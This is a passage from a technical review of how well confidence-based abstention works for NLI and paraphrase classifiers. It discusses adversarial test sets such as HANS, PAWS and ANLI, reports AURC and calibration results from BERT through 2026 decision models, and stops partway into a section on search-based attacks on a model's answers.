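| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47–58% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 40–52% |
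| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48–64% |
| Spelling errors | Swap or replace letters in one word of the hypothesis | 51–68% |

These tests cause different kinds of errors. Antonym pairs have high word overlap, and about 86% of the errors on them were false predictions of entailment. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowers the overlap, and the models switched to "neutral". Some labels are also wrong. When three annotators checked 100 antonym pairs, at least two agreed that the pair was a contradiction in only 86 cases. A system that confidently answers one of the other 14 correctly may therefore be marked wrong, which raises its AURC.

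The fourth adversarial NLI set in the comparison is the handwritten GLUE diagnostic set.

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

QQP has a similar weakness. In about 1,000 of its pairs, the two questions have exactly the same words, and 80% of these pairs are duplicates. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GAPX*, explain that QQP's non-duplicates come from questions on similar topics, so they usually differ in wording as well as meaning. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found only 247 non-duplicates with identical words among QQP's 364,000 training pairs.

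Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset in which such pairs are common. The name stands for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. They generated pairs in two ways:

- Word swapping turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A program tags each word by part of speech or type of name, then refills the sentence with its own words so that the tags stay in the same order. It tries many arrangements, and keeps the best new one if a language model finds it nearly as probable as the original sentence.
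- Back-translation turns "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" into "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia." A translation model produces five German versions of the sentence and five English versions of each, and a filter selects results that keep most of the words, favouring those that change their order.

Word swapping mostly changes the meaning, while back-translation mostly preserves it, so combining them gives a fairly balanced dataset. Zhang and colleagues combined them only for Wikipedia sentences, because the translation models handled Quora questions poorly. Annotators corrected or rejected clumsy sentences produced by swapping. Five people then judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

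PAWS-QQP, the Quora part of PAWS, has 11,988 training pairs and only 677 evaluation pairs, and 31.3% of its pairs are duplicates. PAWS-Wiki has 49,401 training pairs and 8,000 test pairs, with 44.2% duplicates. BERT-base trained on QQP was right on 90.5% of QQP's test data but on 33.5% of PAWS-QQP, where five other models scored between 29% and 39%. Answering "duplicate" every time would score 31.3%. The same BERT model reached 85% when its training data also included PAWS pairs, so it could learn the distinction but hadn't learned it from QQP.

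Better language models raised scores more on HANS than on PAWS. Tu and colleagues trained each model five times, for longer than usual, and averaged the results. BERT-base reached 62.5% on HANS, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with ten times as much pre-training text, reached 77.1%. On PAWS-QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1% and the best model 42.6%. Tu and colleagues think that PAWS-like pairs require more counterexamples in training because their sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, versus 9.2 in HANS) and more complex.

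### Five alternatives to MaxProb

Varshney and colleagues used BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model from 2018. They trained a separate copy on each of SNLI, MNLI, DNLI (NLI pairs from dialogue), QQP, MRPC and SQuAD (a question-answering dataset). For each copy, they compared MaxProb with five other ways of obtaining a confidence score.

In this comparison, Monte Carlo dropout, which Jones and colleagues also tested, runs each input through the model 10 or 30 times with different units switched off. This version combines the outputs, typically by averaging the probabilities, rather than using their variance. If half of the runs give "duplicate" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.61, the average is 0.80, which falls below a threshold of 0.9 that a single run might have passed.

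Label smoothing changes the training target, which is normally a probability of 1 for the correct label. With a smoothing weight of 0.1 and three labels, for example, the target becomes 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others, so training no longer pushes the network towards extreme probabilities. The confidence score is the MaxProb of the network trained this way.

The other three methods add a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. To train it, one runs the classifier on labelled in-domain inputs that it hasn't seen before, and marks each answer as right or wrong. For NLI and duplicate detection, two of the calibrators are random forests (collections of decision trees) that receive the lengths of the two sentences, the probability of each label and the predicted label. The first forest classifies answers as right or wrong, and its probability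 of "right" becomes the confidence. The other forest predicts a number s:

s = 0.5 + MaxProb/2 if the answer is right

s = 0.5 − MaxProb/2 if the answer is wrong

For an answer with a MaxProb of 0.9, the target is 0.95 if the answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a MaxProb of 0.5 has a target of 0.25, so this forest learns to give its lowest scores to confident errors. The third calibrator is a second BERT model that reads the input text itself.

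Calibrators change the ranking of the classifier's answers but not the answers themselves. If a calibrator has a lower AURC than MaxProb on the same test data, its ranking must be better, because the accuracy is identical. Dropout and label smoothing can also change the answers, so their differences in AURC may come from accuracy, ranking or both.

All three calibrators learn from in-domain data. A calibrator for a QQP model is trained on many high-overlap pairs for which "duplicate" is right and very few for which it is wrong, so it has little basis for flagging a confident "duplicate" prediction on a PAWS pair as a likely error.

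### Results on ordinary and out-of-domain data

The AURC figures that follow are multiplied by 100, as in the study. These are the results for MaxProb, with the out-of-domain and adversarial columns averaged over the relevant test sets:

| Training data | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 2.00 | 31.72 | 60.90 |
| MRPC | 6.13 | 40.46 | 63.88 |
| SNLI | 2.78 | 23.34 | 32.40 |
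| MNLI | 5.47 | 16.48 | 28.39 |
| DNLI | 7.36 | 53.59 | 51.85 |
| SQuAD | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |

The models trained on DNLI and SQuAD had less trouble with the adversarial sets than with ordinary data from other sources. For instance, a model trained only on dialogue does badly on photo captions. But the two duplicate-detection models did much worse on the adversarial sets than on the out-of-domain ones.

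On in-domain data, dropout with 30 runs beat MaxProb for all six training sets, reducing AURC by 9% to 13% (from 2.00 to 1.80 for QQP, for example). The largest gain came from the classifying forest on DNLI, which cut AURC from 7.36 to 3.88. The DNLI model was right 94% of the time when it predicted entailment but only 76% of the time when it predicted neutral, and the forest could use the predicted label to rank neutral answers lower. The BERT calibrator more than doubled AURC on the five other training sets. Varshney and colleagues suspect that the inputs the model gets right and wrong have similar text, which makes them hard to tell apart.

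Varshney and colleagues describe the out-of-domain improvement as negligible, which is fair as an average, although a few gains were sizeable. Dropout lowered the QQP model's AURC from 31.72 to 23.61, and the classifying forest lowered the MNLI model's from 16.48 to 14.16. But dropout slightly raised the SNLI model's AURC, from 23.34 to 23.81. No method was reliably better than MaxProb, though someone who tested dropout only on QQP and MRPC would have had good reason to adopt it.

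### Results on adversarial data

The gain from dropout disappears on the adversarial sets. The table gives the adversarial AURC for every method and training set, with values better than MaxProb's in bold.

| Method | QQP | MRPC | SNLI | MNLI | DNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 60.90 | 63.88 | 32.40 | 28.39 | 51.85 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 62.53 | 65.76 | 32.61 | 29.42 | 53.23 | **33.34** |
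| Dropout, 30 runs | 62.52 | 65.62 | 32.47 | 29.18 | 53.24 | **33.05** |
| Label smoothing | 61.92 | 64.99 | **31.70** | 28.55 | 53.67 | – |
| Classifying forest | 61.22 | 64.99 | 33.00 | 29.57 | 52.91 | **33.27** |
| Regression forest | **60.68** | 65.13 | 33.95 | 29.67 | 52.83 | **33.18** |
| BERT calibrator | **60.25** | 64.22 | 40.68 | 35.79 | 58.13 | 47.87 |

Alternatives to MaxProb beat it in seven of 35 comparisons in the adversarial setting, although Varshney and colleagues write that every alternative fails to match it. Label smoothing did better for the SNLI model, as did two calibrators for the QQP model and four of the five scores for question answering. The gains are small, at most 0.7 points, and don't change the general conclusion that none of these methods makes abstention work on adversarial inputs.

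Differences of this size may be noise. If the ranking is random and the error rate is e, the AURC on N inputs has a standard deviation of about √(e(1 − e)/N). That is 1.8 points for the 677 pairs of PAWS-QQP and about 0.9 for the average of PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is less noisy, because the methods share many of their errors. But training also adds noise. Across the five runs by Tu and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on PAWS-QQP and 3.4 on HANS. Varshney and colleagues report one figure per method and no measure of spread.

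Dropout hurts the QQP model by only 1.6 points, but it hurts all five NLI and duplicate-detection models. Varshney and colleagues attribute the harm to the poor accuracy of the individual runs, which fits the previous section's argument about averaging predictors that share a shortcut.

The BERT calibrator has the best adversarial score for QQP, although it was the worst method on QQP's own test data. It probably didn't learn anything useful about PAWS. A calibrator that ranks answers at random can beat MaxProb if MaxProb ranks them slightly worse than chance. On the NLI sets, the same kind of calibrator was 6 to 8 points worse than MaxProb, which suggests MaxProb carries some information there.

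### What an AURC near 61 means

Interpreting the QQP model's AURC of 60.9 on PAWS requires its error rate at full coverage, which Varshney and colleagues don't report. Others have measured this for the same kind of model, BERT-base trained on QQP. Its error rate on PAWS-QQP is 66.5% according to Zhang and colleagues, 63.9% according to Tu and colleagues, 67.1% according to *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020), and 67.8% according to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019).

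*Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* reports an accuracy of 32.94% and an F1 score of 42.68% for BERT. (F1 combines the share of predicted duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds.) Since 212 of the 677 pairs are duplicates, these scores imply that BERT answered "duplicate" 580 times and was right 169 times, and answered "not a duplicate" 97 times and was right 54 times. It therefore called 86% of the pairs duplicates, and was right about those less often than if it had picked them at random.

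For PAWS-Wiki the error rate has to be an assumption. If the model calls every pair a duplicate, it is wrong on 55.8% of them. The formulas from the first section then give these reference values for AURC:

| Ranking | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every right answer above every error | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Random | 66.5 | 55.8 | 61 |
| Every error above every right answer | 94 | 88 | 91 |

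The reported AURC of 60.9 is almost exactly the value for a random ranking. The other published error rates for PAWS-QQP give random values between 60 and 62, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which rate is used. Dropout's 62.5 is close to 62.2, the AURC for a random ranking from a model that calls every pair in both sets a duplicate. If that explains the score, dropout moved BERT closer to following the shortcut on every pair.

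Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence on PAWS-QQP. They ranked pairs by BERT's score for "duplicate" and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would give an area equal to the share of duplicates, 31.3%. BERT reached 35.1%, compared with 96.3% on QQP. Because BERT labels most PAWS pairs "duplicate", ranking duplicates above non-duplicates is nearly the same as ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and its scores did this barely better than chance.

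On QQP, where the error rate is 9.5%, a random ranking would have an AURC of 9.5 and a perfect one 0.5. MaxProb's AURC of 2.00 is 83% of the way from random to perfect. On PAWS, if the estimate is right, it is only about 1% of the way. AURC therefore rises from 2.0 to 60.9 both because the model makes about six times as many errors and because its confidence barely helps to identify them.

Abstaining on low-confidence pairs would therefore leave the error rate about the same. Under the theorem of Jones and colleagues, a stricter threshold should lower accuracy further because it is already below one half, but their proof assumes that margins are symmetric around their mean. That assumption fails if BERT predicts "duplicate" with similar confidence whether it is right or wrong, because the margins then form a small positive group and a larger negative one.

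Much simpler systems would do better on these two test sets. Guessing labels by coin toss and abstaining at random has an expected AURC of 50, and always answering "not a duplicate" has an expected AURC of 38. But both would do far worse than BERT on ordinary questions.

### What the averages hide

The interpretation of the 60.9 depends on an assumed error rate for PAWS-Wiki and an assumed equal weighting of the two PAWS sets in the average. If Varshney and colleagues instead weighted the sets by number of pairs, PAWS-Wiki would dominate the average, a random ranking would have an AURC of about 57, and MaxProb would be ranking answers worse than chance. Even on a single test set, an AURC of 60.9 is possible with any error rate from about 26%, with the worst possible ranking, to about 87%, with a perfect one. Reporting accuracy or E-AURC as well would have removed most of this uncertainty.

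For NLI, the average covers four test sets that tend to cause different mistakes. If MaxProb were useless on HANS for the MNLI model, its AURC there would be about 45, and the other three sets could average about 23 and still produce the reported 28.39. All four could equally be close to 28. In the first case, a service could use the threshold as long as its inputs don't resemble HANS, while in the second it would have a moderate problem everywhere.

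It is also unclear how much of dropout's harm comes from more errors and how much from worse ranking. A breakdown by label would help, like the one in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), which reports PAWS accuracy separately for duplicates and non-duplicates. If dropout raised accuracy on duplicates and lowered it on non-duplicates, that would confirm that it strengthened the shortcut.

The area under a risk-coverage curve (AURC) also doesn't show the curve's shape. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) plots answer quality against coverage for BERT on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test with distracting sentences in the text. BERT's most confident answers were very inaccurate, possibly because it was most confident when a distracting sentence closely resembled the question. A service with a strict confidence threshold would keep exactly those answers. The SQuAD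 model's adversarial AURC of 33.69 could come from a curve like this, where risk is high at low coverage, or from one where risk starts low and rises steadily.

*UAT-LITE* (2026), a later paper that proposes another way to estimate the uncertainty of models like BERT, reports coverage at fixed thresholds separately for two adversarial sets, HANS and ANLI. Temperature scaling generally improved calibration on these sets but left far fewer inputs above the high thresholds. Because temperature scaling hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence, the operator could have kept much the same answers by applying a stricter threshold to the original scores.

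## Newer language models on the same kinds of test

Most of the results so far come from BERT-base, a 2018 model whose confidence was close to useless for abstention on PAWS. Models from 2026 make far fewer errors on ANLI, PAWS and HANS, and where researchers have measured how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, it does much better than chance. But even for the two stronger models tested on ANLI, about a quarter of the errors are in the half of the answers with higher confidence.

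### How people wrote ANLI against a live model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to find a model's errors. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie.

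One passage stated that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer's hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," contradicts the passage, but the model predicted entailment.

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new pairs to the training data and trained a stronger model as the next target. The first target was BERT-large. In the second and third rounds, it was a group of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each turn. The three test sets contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs, all of which the target was confirmed to have misclassified. The table gives the accuracy of several models on these sets, where guessing would score 33%.

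| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large: SNLI, MNLI (target of round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa: also FEVER (fact checking) and round 1 (target of round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa: also round 2 (target of round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

BERT-large gets every pair in the round 1 set wrong, so its selective risk is 100% at every threshold, the worst possible case for abstention. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, gets nearly half of these pairs right. The set is adversarial to BERT-large because Nie and colleagues selected it from that model's errors, and other models make different errors.

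Some weaknesses carry over from one model to another. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI performs below chance on rounds 2 and 3, although the writers in those rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa models trained on more data. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses shared by a whole class of models. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) argues that writers eventually settle on the kinds of reasoning their particular target model does badly. In the first two rounds, more than 30% of the pairs depended on numbers, such as dates and ages.

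For a much later model, ANLI is mainly a hard test, and it is adversarial only to the extent that the model shares weaknesses with BERT and RoBERTa. It also doesn't select for confident errors, because a writer's task ended as soon as the target model chose the wrong label, whether with a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

### Typed decision models

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from typed decision models, which Jev introduced. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026) dates Jev's announcement to September 2026 and lists several open models that followed, including Nimble and Clef. These open models read the input with a language model, then score the possible answers with a small additional component.

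The caller supplies a text or record and one or more questions about it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) lists three types of question. A Choice question asks for one option from a list, a Score question asks for a position on an ordered scale, and a Noul question asks for the probability that a statement is true. NLI can be posed as a Choice question with three options, and duplicate detection as a Noul question. In both cases, MaxProb can be read directly from the output.

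An ordinary language model can do much the same. If the prompt assigns a letter to each option, one can read the model's probability for each letter without generating any text. *Typed Decision Models*, a September 2026 review, found that 21 of 27 papers evaluating a model did not include this baseline, and that the special output format had not yet shown an accuracy advantage of its own.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compares Tev1-4B, a decision model, with Qwen3.5-4B, the model it was built on, using 300 HANS pairs. Tev1-4B got 93.3% right, while Qwen3.5-4B, asked to answer with a single letter, got 89.0%. Delaunay attributes the gain to Tev1's additional training for decisions.

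### ANLI and PAWS in 2026

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on all 3,200 ANLI test pairs without giving it any examples. They also tested two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, using the probabilities of the option letters. Jev scored 81.4% on round 1, 74.0% on round 2 and 67.7% on round 3. On the English part of AfriXNLI, a non-adversarial NLI dataset, it scored 90.5%.

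The third round has long been hard. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six open models on the round's development set, and none scored above 70%, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

The next table combines the three rounds. Its last column is calculated from the two accuracies and would be 50% for a random ranking and 0% for a perfect one.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident half | Share of all errors in that half |
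|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.9% | 0.102 | 86.9% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% | 0.092 | 88.0% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.9% | 0.417 | 63.2% | 40% |

Abstaining on the less confident half of the inputs cuts Jev's error rate from 26% to 13% of the answers given. A service that needs an error rate of 2% or 3% would have to abstain on far more than half of these inputs.

Raising the confidence threshold continues to improve Jev's accuracy, which is 80.0% on the most confident four fifths of its answers and 86.9% on the most confident half. With an AURC of 0.128, these figures imply that its selective risk averages roughly 6% at coverages below one half. Jev's most confident answers are therefore its most reliable, unlike BERT's on Adversarial SQuAD.

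Jev's ranking on ANLI is about as good as one would expect on an ordinary test of similar difficulty. Its error rate there is 26.1%, so a random ranking would have an AURC of 0.261 and a perfect one 0.037. Jev's AURC is about 60% of the way from random to perfect. On Financial PhraseBank, a test of sentiment in financial news, its accuracy is almost the same, at 73.0%, and its AURC of 0.118 is 66% of the way. On Emotion, a set of short texts with noisy labels, it gets only 47% of the way.

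Gemma, by contrast, gets barely half of the pairs right and has an ECE of 0.417. If it is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean MaxProb is about 0.96, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject few answers. Ranking its answers by confidence helps only a little, since the most confident half are still wrong 37% of the time. Its accuracy is just above 50%, the point at which stricter thresholds begin to help in the theorem of Jones and colleagues.

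These selective results combine all three rounds. Jev's error rate is 32% on round 3 and 19% on round 1, so its confident answers may well be less reliable on round 3 than across all rounds.

On the 8,000 test pairs of PAWS, Jev is right 85.0% of the time, Qwen 83.6% and Gemma 74.1%. Their ECEs are 0.040, 0.056 and 0.196. Deußer and colleagues report AURC only for Choice questions, and they posed PAWS as a Noul, so there is no direct measure of how well confidence ranks these answers. Jev's AURC must still be lower (better) than BERT's. At Jev's error rate of 15%, a random ranking has an AURC of 0.15 and the worst possible ranking has 0.43, while the BERT model that Varshney and colleagues trained on QQP averaged 0.61 over the PAWS sets.

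Jev's low ECE on PAWS does not show whether a strict threshold would work. Suppose half of its answers have a MaxProb above 0.93. If they were perfectly calibrated, at most 7% would be wrong. But an ECE of 0.04 over all pairs allows an average gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy in that half, which could raise its error rate to as much as 15%, no better than at full coverage. The true rate is probably lower, and anyone with the published responses could calculate it.

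### Small models and the constituent shortcut

Some current models still fail on HANS. Delaunay tested seven open decision models on 300 pairs from HANS and 300 from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. The "constituent traps" in the table are the 86 HANS pairs in which the hypothesis is a clause or phrase of the premise but does not follow from it.

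| Model | Parameters | e-SNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Accuracy on constituent traps | HANS ECE | HANS E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.4 billion | 96.0% | 73.7% | 16% | 0.178 | 0.084 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 86.7% | 67.7% | 21% | 0.189 | 0.136 |
| d1-3B | 3 billion | 91.7% | 94.3% | 88% | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 93.3% | 93.3% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 93.7% | 89.3% | 73% | 0.087 | 0.040 |
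| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 88.3% | 92.3% | 95% | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Clef-27B | 27 billion | 92.3% | 92.3% | 90% | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Laya-421M is the most accurate model on e-SNLI but the second worst on HANS, so someone choosing by accuracy on ordinary data would have picked a model that still relies on a known shortcut. Both small models predict entailment for 76% of the HANS pairs, although only half are entailments. They are 81% to 99% accurate on the other two shortcuts, much better than on constituent pairs. Constituent pairs make up more than half of Delaunay's sample but only a third of HANS, so both models would probably score several points higher on the full set.

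With 300 pairs, an accuracy near 93% has a margin of error of about three points, so most differences among the larger models could be due to chance. The gap of at least 15 points between them and the two small models is too large to be sampling error. Size is a plausible cause, because Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B come from the same company and build on the same family of language models. But only two models have fewer than one billion parameters and none has between one and three billion, so it is hard to say at what size the shortcut disappears.

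The answer format also affects accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B is right on 83% of the constituent traps when it has to choose a letter, but on only 49% when it writes out its probabilities and the words that support its answer. Gemma4-8B gets 98% of the traps right in the same written format, but only because it rarely predicts entailment. It is right on just 43% of the entailed pairs.

### What recalibration repairs on HANS

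Temperature scaling cuts Tev1-0.8B's ECE on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037. Delaunay fitted the temperature on four fifths of the pairs and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every pair had been tested. After scaling, the model's stated confidence roughly matches its accuracy on average.

Temperature scaling leaves the ranking essentially the same, because it cannot reorder answers when there are only two labels. Suppose a wrong answer has a MaxProb of 0.95, and two right answers have 0.90 and 0.70. A temperature of 3 lowers these to 0.73, 0.68 and 0.57. All three now look suitably uncertain, but the wrong answer still ranks highest, so any threshold that accepts either right answer also accepts the wrong one.

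Tev1-0.8B has an E-AURC of 0.136, about halfway between a perfect ranking (0) and a random one (0.264 at this accuracy). Abstaining on its least confident answers is therefore worthwhile, and recalibration makes it easier to choose a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, recalibration would also make the system safer by making it answer less often. A stricter threshold on the original scores would have the same effect.

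The repair also required labelled HANS pairs. Tev1-0.8B's ECE on e-SNLI was only 0.037 before any correction, so a temperature fitted there would be close to 1 and would leave most of the overconfidence on HANS. No single temperature would suit both kinds of input, so a service that receives both would have to tell them apart to correct each one.

A separate problem arises when a program computes confidence before it merges labels. The decision models in Delaunay's study choose among three NLI labels, so Delaunay adds the neutral and contradiction probabilities to get "non-entailment" for HANS. But Ollama, the software that ran the models, computes confidence from the highest of the three separate probabilities, using the same rescaling that Jev's documentation describes. The first row below is Delaunay's example, and the other two are invented.

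| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Answer on HANS | MaxProb after merging | Ollama's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | non-entailment | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | non-entailment | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | entailment | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the model assigns almost no probability to entailment and splits the rest between neutral and contradiction, which HANS treats as a single label. Ollama still gives this answer less than half the confidence of the much less certain answer in the third row. This is especially harmful on HANS because the small models' errors are mostly false predictions of entailment, and ranking correct "non-entailment" answers lower leaves those errors nearer the top.

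For all seven decision models, Ollama's score ranked the HANS answers less well than MaxProb computed after merging the labels. With Ollama's score, E-AURC rose from 0.136 to 0.191 for Tev1-0.8B and from 0.010 to 0.017 for Clef-Flash-9B. On e-SNLI, where no labels need merging, the two scores gave identical rankings. Merging the labels before taking the higher probability fixes the problem.

Ollama's confidence formula had also changed between versions. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, an earlier version returned a confidence of 0.632 and the later one 0.844. With a threshold of 0.8, the update alone would have turned this abstention into an answer.

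### Larger commercial models

Recent studies of confidence in the leading commercial models use tests other than ANLI, HANS and PAWS. For example, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy science questions.

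This pattern can arise simply because confidence is a noisy indicator of accuracy. When questions get harder, accuracy falls by more than confidence does. Deußer and colleagues similarly found that Jev's ECE tended to be higher where its accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 22 datasets. One should therefore expect overconfidence on any test that lowers accuracy a great deal, whether or not it was designed to mislead.

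A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well calibrated it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *CaliDist* (2026) does cover NLI, using MNLI and a set of scientific sentence pairs. How reliable the confidence of today's leading models is on adversarial sentence pairs remains an open question.

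Most of these studies rely on stated confidence, which can rank answers less accurately than the model's internal probabilities. Delaunay compared the two on HANS. For Gemma4-8B, the internal probabilities of the answer letters produced a ranking about 62% of the way from random to perfect, compared with 35% for the probabilities the model wrote. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 60% and 48%. A service with access only to a model's written output may therefore have a weaker basis for abstaining.

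### Could the models have seen the test items?

ANLI, PAWS and HANS have been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on them. A model would tend to answer memorised items correctly and confidently, which would raise its accuracy and make its confidence look more useful than it is on new inputs.

Madaan and colleagues looked for this effect in two models they trained from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They marked a test item as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training data, then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the unmarked items. They marked large parts of SNLI and MNLI but found virtually no difference in accuracy, probably because the premises come from public texts that circulate without the labels. HANS had almost no matches with the training data. Nearly every ANLI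 item had at least one match, so the strictest setting left too few unmarked items for a reliable comparison.

That is good evidence about those two models, but not about Jev, whose training data are unpublished. Matching word sequences also cannot detect whether a model was trained on sentences made from the HANS templates with different nouns.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Jev did better on subjects that require calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), although it writes out no working and its maker lists arithmetic as a weakness. Both open models did worse on the calculation subjects. Changing the order of the options left Jev's accuracy at 94.3%, so it had not memorised answer letters. Hiding the question lowered its accuracy to 31.5%, so the options alone did not reveal the answer. Neither test rules out that Jev had memorised questions together with their answers.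 Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation, and advise caution about Jev's results on other long-established English tests.

ANLI shows no such anomaly. Jev and Qwen have nearly identical accuracy on it. Jev's accuracy falls from round to round, as it did for earlier models, and is 14 points lower in the third round than in the first. It would probably not drop this much if Jev had memorised the pairs.

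A more likely form of exposure is training on the other pairs in these datasets. ANLI has 162,865 training pairs and PAWS also has a training set, and a company building a model for such decisions has good reason to use them. Adding ANLI's training pairs, along with FEVER, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the ANLI test sets from 31% to 54%. This is legitimate learning, but it turns an adversarial test into an in-domain one. A good score then shows that the model can handle the shortcuts its developers knew about, but is much weaker evidence that it can handle shortcuts nobody has catalogued yet.

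According to *TypedBench* (2026), the reported scores of one open decision model come from a version that its developers fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training data.

### Disputed labels

Some confident "errors" may be on pairs whose official label is doubtful. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI to study disagreement between annotators. It has 100 additional human labels for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs and 1,500 MNLI pairs. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the official labels with the majority choice among the 100 new ones, 25% of the SNLI labels and 32% of the MNLI labels in this set changed. These pairs are harder than average, so the share in the full datasets is probably smaller.

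One pair has the premise "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." Of the 100 people who labeled it, 66 chose entailment and 32 chose neutral. Llama 3.1 405B also predicted entailment, which counts as an error because the official label is neutral. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI predictions that counted as errors for this model and found some ambiguity in every one. When the majority labels replaced the official ones, the model's accuracy on the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI rose from 64% to 70%.

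A model can be very confident about a pair that divides people, because its probabilities do not closely match human opinion. Its answer may then count as a confident error. If the probabilities did match, the campaign pair would get a MaxProb of 0.66, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject it. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) found that the language models of the time failed to reproduce the disagreement in ChaosNLI. Madaan and colleagues found that larger models come closer, though their probabilities still differ from human opinion much more than two groups of people differ from each other.

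Collecting data against a live model makes label errors a bigger problem, because a mislabelled pair looks like a successful attack. In ANLI's first round, the checkers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors, compared with about half in the two later rounds. As the target model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are really disputes about the label. This makes the checkers' second opinion important, and ANLI's test sets include only the errors they confirmed.

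An expert who reviewed 500 ANLI pairs per round from the development sets still found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. If the test sets are similar, such pairs could explain only part of Jev's 13% error rate on the half of ANLI where it is most confident. Assuming Jev was right about all the debatable pairs but was marked wrong, the rate would fall to about 9% if they are spread evenly, or about 5% if they are all in the confident half.

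Disputed labels explain even fewer of the errors on HANS. The two small models get about one in five constituent traps right, while most of the larger models get about nine in ten right.

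## Search-based attacks on the answer and on the confidence score

A search-based attack, unlike a fixed test set, estimates the worst case for one particular model. The true worst case may be worse, because a better search, or one allowed more queries and edits, might find an error that this one missed.

Success rates in such attacks therefore look high next to ordinary error rates. If a model errs on only 1% of the harmless rewordings of a sentence, a program that tries 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of finding an error. If only one rewording in 1,000 produces an error with a confidence above 0.9, the chance of finding one is about 10% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. A confidence threshold increases the number of tries an attack needs but does not rule it out, and a search guided by the model's scores usually needs fewer tries than a random one.

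An edit is valid only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. Otherwise the model may be right to change its answer.

### Four outcomes for a system that abstains

Suppose a model correctly predicts, with a MaxProb of 0.94, that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The system answers only when MaxProb is above 0.9. An attacker then rewords the premise without changing its meaning. The numbers in the table are invented.

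| Outcome | Answer after the edit | MaxProb | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | contradiction | 0.95 | The system gives a wrong answer |
| Error with low confidence | neutral | 0.55 | The system abstains, as it should |
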